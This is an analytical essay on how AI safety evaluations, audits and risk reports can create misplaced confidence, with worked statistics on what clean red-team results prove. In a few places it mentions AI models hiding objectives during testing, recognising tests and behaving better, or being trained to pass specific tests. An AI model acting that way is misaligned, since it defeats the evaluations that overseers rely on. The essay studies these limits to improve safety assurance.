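# When Mature Safety Processes Create Misplaced Confidence in AI Deployments

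## Safety processes, confidence and risk

Organisations that build or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually check them before release and publish some account of the results. These checks are safety controls, a term that covers any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers, a review by a second team, or a test that a model must pass before launch. A pass is a result that lets a deployment go ahead because a test, audit or review found no disqualifying problem.

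A safety process can change a system's risk, because people fix some of the problems that the checks reveal. It also changes what people believe about the risk, and they act on that belief. Misplaced confidence is belief in a system's safety that is stronger than the evidence supports. It can arise even when an organisation follows every step of a careful, well-documented process.

Such processes are recent for the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework for them in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

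### The controls between a model and its release

The basic control is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers give the model tasks and compare its score with a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes two long virology tasks on which the company treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Partly because of such results, Anthropic treated the model as one that could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, and released it behind filters and access restrictions. Confidence in that release therefore has to rest on the filters and restrictions, since the scores were evidence of risk. Anthropic ran most of the card's tests in-house, and outside testers' results also informed the launch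 decision.

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, usually by someone outside the team responsible for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims. It grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, they can rule out material deception by the company. The best current audits reach only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. An audit described as independent may therefore still depend heavily on trusting the company.

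A certificate is a certifying body's statement that a product or organisation met a fixed standard, and buyers often rely on it instead of doing their own inspection. *Entries Tagged "security theater"*, a series of posts by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, includes a case from cloud computing that the news organisation ProPublica uncovered. In late 2024, US government reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" for a Microsoft cloud service. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises such services, authorised it anyway with a kind of buyer-beware notice, so an agency that checked only whether the service was authorised would have missed the reviewers' concerns.

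Developers also publish their own assessments. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests and safety assessment. A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks that remain after safeguards. Internal experts write the report, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and make decisions about deployment. The policy requires outside review in limited circumstances, chiefly when a report covers models that can automate AI research and the company has cut important information from the public version.

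The same policy provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic kept to its main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a clean result would show that the company kept those commitments but would provide very little evidence about whether the models are safe. A reader who skims the word "compliant" could easily take it to mean that they are.

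Finally, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic recommends something close to this for the whole industry. For instance, it says that when AI systems have wide access to sensitive assets, their developer should make "a strong argument" that the systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. A safety case is the most ambitious of these documents because it has to connect many separate findings to a conclusion about the deployed system.

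Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether promised safeguards exist. Few of these people can inspect the evidence, because much of it is confidential, often for good reason, and understanding it takes expertise. They rely on a passing result instead.

### Risk and belief about risk

Suppose a deployment carries a 1% chance of serious harm, and a new review process lowers it to 0.7%. The people who rely on the review, however, now believe the chance is 0.2%. The process has made the system safer, but it has also created misplaced confidence, because these people underestimate the risk by half a percentage point.

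In practice nobody can measure the 0.7% directly. People have only evidence about it, so the usable standard is whether a belief goes beyond that evidence. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applies a standard of this kind to AI governance. It calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the inference from what testers observed to what the developer asserts. A fragile claim may still be true, so someone can be overconfident about a system that turns out to be safe.

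People's beliefs about a risk can also change when the risk itself has not. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned model behaviour as "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty after recent incidents. Anthropic may have been too confident in its earlier rating.

### Security theater

Schneier has written about the gap between feeling safe and being safe for two decades, mostly with airports and hospitals in mind. He coined the term security theater in 2003. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines it as "security primarily designed to make you feel more secure". In a 2022 essay, Schneier describes it as measures that look as though they are doing something but aren't. The first definition depends on the designer's purpose and the second on the effect, which matters more for judging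 AI controls because sincere people can run a useless check for years. In this sense, security theater means measures that make people feel safer without making them safer.

*The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (Schneier, 2008) argues that people base most security decisions on how safe they feel rather than how safe they are. Someone who wants to reassure them can therefore make them safer and hope they notice, or make them feel safer without changing anything else and hope they don't notice. Feeling matches reality when people have enough good and bad examples to draw a conclusion and emotion doesn't cloud their judgment. Burglaries are common, so buyers soon learn whether a new burglar alarm works. But if a country has no terrorist attacks before or after it introduces a new antiterrorism system, nobody can tell whether the system works.

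Misplaced confidence in AI is easier to correct for some risks than for others. Users see wrong answers every day and can adjust their trust. There have so far been hardly any examples of the catastrophic harms that risk reports address, so a mistaken belief about them could last a long time.

Schneier defends some security theater. On a hospital visit, he noticed that newborns wore electronic ankle bracelets that set off an alarm at the ward doors. About 233 infants had been abducted in the United States over 22 years. With roughly 4 million births a year, that is about one baby in 375,000, while infant mortality was one in 145. He concluded that the bracelets were there mainly to calm mothers, and that this was a reasonable use of a cheap device. When people are more afraid than the facts warrant, a measure that only reassures them makes their beliefs more accurate.

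The bracelet figures show that abductions are rare, so the bracelets cannot prevent many. This supports the claim that they are poor value, but the argument needs evidence that they have no effect. Schneier cites no measurement of how many abductions they prevent, and a control may work well against a tiny risk.

Schneier's defence of security theater also depends on people's fear exceeding the danger, which can change. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, reports that an audience member at one of Schneier's talks objected that if the danger grows, people will still feel safe and will underestimate the threat. This objection is especially strong for AI, because a new model can change the danger within months while the reassuring measure stays in place.

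### Why institutions keep weak controls

A weak control can survive without anyone intending to deceive. *Rational Astrologies and Security* (Kelsey and Schneier, 2025) borrows Randy Steve Waldman's term "rational astrology" for something that people treat as though it works, for social or institutional reasons, despite little evidence that it does. The practice is rational for the person who keeps it up.

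Schneier (2025), in an extract from *Rational Astrologies and Security*, gives two reasons. The first is the principal-agent problem, in which the person who makes a decision has different incentives from the people it affects. A developer may find it easier to follow an outdated security rule than to persuade a boss to drop it, even if users would be better off without it. The second is that an institution may need an answer to a problem that has no good answer. It has to show regulators, customers or a jury that it did all that could be done, "even if 'all that could be done' wasn't very much".

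That second reason applies to parts of AI safety. A law or a customer may require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and a developer with no method that can establish this will submit the tests it has. Even if everyone involved is honest, the resulting file contains less evidence than its length suggests.

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power describes a similar pattern across whole societies. Auditing exploded in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from finance to medicine, technology, the environment and teaching, which Power traces to political demands for accountability. The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, refers to what auditors end up examining. They inspect the records and internal control systems that an organisation builds for outsiders to check, and may leave the work itself largely unexamined. Anthropic's yearly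 procedural review raises the same concern.

Power's account interprets a social trend. It cannot show how often audits fail or whether a given audit reduces harm, which would have to be measured. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) uses the logic of the audit trail to explain why auditing persists, and adds that auditing does not inherently subvert value and may enhance it. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) presents a later model of the audit trail as an answer to criticisms of the original idea.

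### Four ways a control can relate to what people believe about it

Some controls have no effect on risk, so all the confidence they create is misplaced. These controls are theater in the strict sense, and Schneier counts the airport limit on liquids among them. In March 2020, the US Transportation Security Administration let passengers carry 12-ounce bottles of hand sanitizer, well above the usual 3.4 ounces, and he took the ease of the exception as proof that the limit had never mattered. That conclusion is somewhat hasty, because an agency might relax a useful rule in a pandemic. To show that a control does nothing, someone has to compare outcomes with and without it.

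Other controls work, but on a narrower risk than people suppose. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has a given capability or to put bounds on its bias, but insufficient to show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. This mistake is hard to spot from inside an organisation because the test results are correct, and the error is in treating them as evidence of more than the test measured.

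A control can also work at first and then become less effective. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it, or as users change their habits. They want each finding to state its assumptions and expire automatically when those no longer hold. Tests also become less useful through saturation, when models improve until nearly all score close to the maximum.

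Some controls do work as people believe they do. Schneier credits reinforced cockpit doors and passengers' readiness to fight back with making flying safer since the September 2001 attacks. If he is right, confidence in the doors is well placed, and dismissing them as security theater would also be a mistake.

A pass looks the same from outside in all four cases. One process may also contain several of them. For example, it may include a filter that stops casual misuse as intended and an audit of a model version that the company has since replaced.

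### How a real improvement can go with more harm

Total harm can rise even when a safety control works, if people respond to the control by deploying more. For example, a company might have 100 deployments, each with a 1% chance of causing serious harm. A new safety process cuts that chance by 30%, to 0.7%, and this encourages the company to double its deployments. The expected number of deployments that cause serious harm then rises from 1 to 1.4.

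| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployments | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of serious harm in each | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Expected number of serious harms | 1.0 | 1.4 |

If a safety process cuts risk per deployment by 30% and the number of deployments doubles, expected harm rises by 40%. In general, if a process cuts risk per deployment by a fraction *c* and the number of deployments grows by a factor *g*, expected harm changes by a factor of (1 − *c*) × *g*, here 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. With a 30% cut, deployments can grow by about 43% before expected harm exceeds its original level. If deployments double, the process has to halve the risk per deployment to keep expected harm the same.

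The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the new deployments are as dangerous as the old ones and do not replace anything more dangerous. If the company starts with marketing copy and later moves into hospitals, the true figure is higher. If its product displaces a more dangerous rival, harm across the market may fall. More deployments also bring more benefits, so a company that understood the 30% correctly might accept the extra harm.

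Managers with misplaced confidence in the process can't make that choice. Suppose they believed it had cut the risk of serious harm per deployment by 80%, to 0.2%. They would expect 0.4 serious harms from 200 deployments, and would approve the expansion thinking it would reduce serious harms by 60%, when it would actually increase them by 40%.

The same arithmetic applies if the company deploys no more than before but drops another precaution. Suppose human reviewers had been stopping half of the harms that would otherwise occur, and managers now think the reviewers are unnecessary. Removing them doubles the risk per deployment. If the risk had first been cut by 30%, expected harm again ends up 40% higher than it was originally.

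## How much a passed test can prove

A manager who wants to expand a deployment after a pass needs to know how far that pass should lower the estimated risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the answer from two facts about the test: how often unsafe systems pass it and how often safe ones do. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the pass rate of unsafe systems divided by the pass rate of safe systems. The rule is simplest when written in odds:

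odds that the system is unsafe, after the pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio

Suppose unsafe models pass a test 20% of the time and safe models pass it 80% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 0.25. If a model passes, someone who thought it equally likely to be safe or unsafe should move from 1 to 1 odds that it is unsafe to 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. Someone who thought it 90% likely to be unsafe should lower that estimate to 69%. If unsafe models pass as often as safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass should not change anyone's estimate, however much work went into the test.

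### What zero failures rule out

Many safety tests count harmful outputs, and zero is the most reassuring result. Surgeons had to interpret the same result when some of them reported series of keyhole operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a rule that the statistician James Hanley had published in 1983. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

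This "rule of three" assumes that each trial has the same chance *p* of harm and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero harms in 520 prompts therefore gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174. The limit is much higher for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports an upper limit of 13.9% for zero false detections in 20 trials.

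The 95% means that if the true harm rate were 0.57% or more, a clean run of 520 prompts would happen at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.57%, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include that prior knowledge openly in the calculation, because a cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions when someone later relies on it.

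### Common harms and rare harms

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the likelihood ratio of a clean result for AI safety tests. (Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults.) Let *p*ᵤ be the harm rate of an unsafe model and *p*ₛ the harm rate of an acceptable one. After *n* independent prompts with no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

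[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model produces harm on 0.1% of such prompts and an acceptable model on 0.05%. The unsafe model would pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time and the acceptable one 77.1% of the time, which gives a clean result a likelihood ratio of 0.77. For someone who started out undecided, a clean result would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 43.5%, leaving them almost as uncertain as before.

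If both rates were ten times higher, at 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 clean prompts would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, and an even prior would fall to roughly 7%. That is strong evidence from an inexpensive test, so ordinary benchmarks are informative about common harms. Kaur stresses this half of the result in response to critics who have concluded that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

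The formula can also be solved for the number of prompts. The table gives Kaur's figures, with the acceptable rate always set at half the unsafe rate. The last column gives the number of prompts needed to meet a simpler standard, that a model with the unsafe rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result.

| Harm rate if unsafe | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold | Prompts to cut the odds a hundredfold | Prompts for a false pass rate below 5% |
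| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts. The eight public test suites that Kaur examined contain 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven of them have the 299 needed at a 1% harm rate, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. If the largest feasible test has 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000.

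The size of the reduction to demand depends on the stakes. Kaur derives the required likelihood ratio as 1/(*L* × *O*), where *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily, and *O* is the prior odds that the model is unsafe. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 prompts for a 1% harm and 92,097 for a 0.01% harm.

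These numbers depend on which two harm rates are compared. Kaur uses a factor of two because safety reports often claim a halved harm rate, but 0.1% and 0.05% are so close that any test would struggle to distinguish them. If an acceptable model had a harm rate of practically zero, the likelihood ratio of the clean AdvBench run would be 0.59, and an even prior would fall to 37%. That is still weak evidence, though stronger than in Kaur's comparison, where the prior falls only to 43.5%. Kaur also assumes the harm rates, because developers have published few measured ones.

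Kaur finds that at a 1% harm rate, a clean run of 520 prompts provides only 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single harmful output. The gap is small because an unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs in such a run, so seeing only one is also reassuring. Below a rate of about 0.13%, the single failure becomes the stronger evidence. In the 0.1% example, it raises an even prior that the model is unsafe to 61%.

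### Related prompts and repeated answers

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. Benchmark authors often write them from a modest number of templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse its siblings. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The likelihood ratio in the worked example rises from 0.77 to roughly 0.93, and the even prior falls only to 48%. (This is an approximation. Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.)

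People can also misjudge what counts as one trial. In the 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report in the card how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can therefore put limits on the share of prompts that sometimes produce harm, but not on the share of responses that are harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

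Sampling each prompt once or a few times can miss many prompts that sometimes produce harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always picking the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 varied answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious model, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

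An AI judge scored those answers, and its mistakes could account for part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests as harmful even if every answer were harmless. The judge's error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower than that, since it marked only 17.9% of requests for that model, but the exact figures are still somewhat uncertain.

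Test results can also depend on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that the Phi-4 model's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase. A tester who tried only the original wording would have had no sign of this risk.

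A clean test result puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers type.

### Discrimination matters more than attack success

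Skilled red-teamers adapt each prompt to the model's last answer. Kaur's formula still applies to their work if a whole campaign counts as one trial. It requires the chance that a campaign elicits harm from an unsafe model and the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harm, which gives at most one of these numbers. The table shows how strongly a campaign that elicits no harm supports the conclusion that a model is acceptable, in three invented cases based on Kaur's.

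| Campaign succeeds against an unsafe model | Campaign succeeds against an acceptable model | Likelihood ratio of one failed campaign | Even prior becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 50% |

The attack is equally powerful against an unsafe model in every row. The rows differ in how well it distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones, which Kaur calls discrimination. If a method breaks acceptable and unsafe models alike, its failure on one occasion is probably luck. At the 0.1% and 0.05% harm rates, a single campaign of the kind in the top row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts, so improving attacks can be a much more efficient way to gather evidence than adding prompts.

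The gain disappears if testers miscount the trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. Testers also have to estimate both success rates. To estimate the rate against unsafe models, they need a positive control, a model known to have the fault. The estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the test and behaves better than the control did. The rate against acceptable models is even harder to estimate because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

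Kaur offers a reporting template for clean results. For each category of harm, the developer would state:

- what counted as a trial, how many trials there were, and how many produced harm
- how many answers the testers drew per prompt, and how strongly related prompts were correlated
- the upper limit on the harm rate, with and without a correction for that correlation
- the success rates against unsafe and acceptable models, and the resulting likelihood ratio
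- the strongest claim that these numbers support, and whether the harm is probably too rare for this kind of test to rule out

A developer already has most of this information when the test ends. Yet in nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harms and trials.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

Developers rarely rely on one test, but the value of additional passes depends on whether the tests miss the same unsafe models. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of unsafe models. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 1% of unsafe models. If they miss exactly the same models, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. Suppose also that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, and that safe models always pass. After two passes, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 1% if the misses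 are independent and about 9% if they are identical, even though the test record looks the same in both cases.

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence decades ago. They hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by majority vote. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows how much this approach depends on independence. If errors were independent, three versions that each fail once in a million runs, at one run per second, would together fail with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

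John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment did the most to discredit the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this can happen even when the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure suggests that the input is hard and that the next version will probably fail too.

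The same thing can happen with AI checks. If 10% of unsafe models have well-hidden faults, and each of two checks misses 91% of those models but only 1% of the rest, then each check misses 10% of unsafe models overall. Even if the checks have nothing else in common, 8.3% of unsafe models get past both. That is much closer to the 10% that would get past if both checks missed exactly the same models than to the 1% that would get past if their misses were independent.

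Recent studies of AI systems have found this kind of overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs written by twelve AI models. A majority vote among five programs gained less than half the reliability it would have gained if the programs had failed independently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured a set of defences around one language model and traced 71% of the association between their failures to how easily the undefended model produced each harmful behaviour. The behaviours it produced most easily look a lot like Littlewood and Strigini's hard inputs.

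A second layer can still help. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for several layers because no single safety technique is dependable enough, and even Nogueira's vote made the programs more reliable. But it is a mistake to multiply the checks' miss rates together without measuring how often they miss the same thing.

### Repeated attempts

Repeating one test creates the opposite problem, because independence between tries makes an unsafe model more likely to pass at least once. Suppose an unsafe model passes a noisy test one time in ten. In ten independent tries, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the developer reports only the successful try, the reader sees a pass on a test with a 10% false pass rate, although the full procedure had a false pass rate of about 65%.

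If a safe model passes a test nine times in ten and an unsafe model passes one time in ten, a pass on a single try lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 50% to 10% (a likelihood ratio of 0.11). A report of "at least one pass in ten independent tries" lowers it only to 39% (a likelihood ratio of 0.65). If the full results were one pass and nine failures, disclosing them would reverse the conclusion, because they would be overwhelming evidence that the model is unsafe.

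The 65% assumes that the model stays the same and that each try has fresh, independent noise. Developers normally change a model after it fails. The change may fix the fault, which makes the later pass stronger evidence, or it may train the model to pass this particular test. A reader can't tell which happened without knowing how many attempts there were and what changed between them. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who tries ten scoring rules or ten versions of the prompts and publishes the most favourable result.

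### Proving that very rare failures are absent

Aviation faced the problem of rare failures long before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an engineer can conclude when software has run for some time without failing. They assume that the failure rate is constant, that the test conditions represent real use, and that the engineer starts with no particular view about the rate. Under these assumptions, software that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a probability of *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀) of surviving a further *t* hours. After a thousand hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of surviving another thousand. To have the same chance of surviving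 a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure.

They admit that a complete absence of prior views is unrealistic, so they also consider an engineer who has some. In their example, the engineer wants to conclude, after a thousand-hour test without failure, that the software has even odds of running for a million hours without failing. The engineer can reach that conclusion only by starting with a 46% belief that the software would last a million hours, so nearly all the final confidence was there before the test began.

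That prior belief might come from a good track record, but a short record supports only a modest belief. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92%. The formula assumes the projects are independent and equally difficult, which favors a developer whose next model is more capable than the last ten.

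Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. AI testers have one advantage in that they can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel and much faster than people would use it. Butler and Finelli accept that such accelerated testing can work for some systems, but someone still has to judge whether each output is correct.

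Testers can also use importance sampling to estimate the rate of a rare harm more efficiently than by direct sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that produces the harmful output often, then reweight each result by how likely the original model was to produce it. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling in the setting they could check best.

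*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small test. It uses 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

These methods avoid Kaur's limit, which assumes independent draws from the unaltered model, but they have their own conditions. Importance sampling of this kind needs access to the model's internal weights, which outside auditors often lack. Yang and colleagues tested it only on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier systems. Jones and colleagues assume that real users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods that search for inputs triggering a rare behaviour often find none for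 the rarest targets and return an estimate of exactly zero, which is another misleading clean result.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every number so far is correct only if the reasoning behind it is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

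A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, but a careful reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

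A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. One key paper used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being unsound.

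The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year. The case supports the claim that expert safety arguments contain undetected flaws. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the result depends heavily on P(*X* | not *A*), for which Ord and colleagues have no good estimate either.

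One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated probability is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. For the same reason, their correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might move a 10% estimate to 10.001%.

Applied to an AI test, the formula limits how far more testing can lower the estimated risk. Suppose a very large test supports a harm rate of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the automated grader can't recognise this kind of harm at all. If it can't, the rate might be one in a thousand. The overall estimate is then about 11 in a million. Ten times as many prompts would lower it only to about 10 in a million, because the remaining risk comes from the grader. Adding a second automated grader that fails for different reasons would lower the estimate far more. Ord and colleagues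 make the general point that independent arguments reduce the risk that remains when we rely on a single argument.

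## How people's confidence responds to safeguards, certificates and extra information

Bayes' rule determines how much a passed test should change an estimate of risk. People rarely do that calculation, and psychologists have been measuring what they do instead since at least the 1960s. Most of the experiments are about patients, spacecraft, bicycles or face masks. A smaller group measures how often people follow an AI system's advice.

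### Longer files and growing confidence

The psychologist Stuart Oskamp published the classic experiment in 1965 as *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*. Eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students read the case history of a real young man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and stated how likely each answer was to be right. Every question had five options, so guessing would score 20% on average.

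After the first instalment, which gave a few lines of basic facts, the judges got 26.0% of the answers right and expected to get 33.2%. After the fourth, they got 27.8% right and expected 52.8%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy had grown from 7 percentage points to 25. Accuracy was 23.0% after the second instalment and 28.4% after the third, while confidence rose at every stage.

This was one patient and one set of very hard questions, and perhaps the file contained little that helped answer them. But Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie found a similar pattern when people predicted American college football games. In *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence* (2008), they gave people increasing amounts of information, and over three studies confidence increased more than accuracy did. They attribute this to people not allowing for their limited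 ability to combine many pieces of information.

Someone who reads a long system card may be in the same position. The card's length is weak evidence about the model's safety, because a developer with an unsafe model can write just as many pages. Long cards can still be useful, since the extra pages may contain the one result that ought to stop the release. But a reader who is more confident after reading the card should be able to name the finding that raised their confidence.

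### Near misses that people count as successes

A near miss is an event in which luck helped to prevent a failure. For example, a chatbot might give a user dangerous instructions that the user happens to ignore. If a second filter had blocked the instructions as designed, this would not be a near miss, because luck would have had little to do with it. Near misses should be alarming, because they show that part of the protection has failed.

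In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge near misses. Participants, who included students as well as NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission had failed differently from both.

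In a second set of studies, participants made risky choices themselves. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data and gave some participants an additional paragraph about near misses. Those who received it chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers had considered whether people were reasoning well, since a system that has survived several close calls may be sturdier than it looked. If people can feel safer without changing their estimate, a committee could report the same risk figure from one release to the next while becoming steadily more willing to accept it, and nobody reading the reports would notice.

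This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much information people lose when they record a near miss as a success. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then watches it for a month.

| What happens in the month | Chance if unsafe | Chance if safe | Probability of unsafe becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing goes wrong | 80% | 98% | 45% |
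| Near miss | 15% | 1.9% | 89% |
| Serious harm | 5% | 0.1% | 98% |

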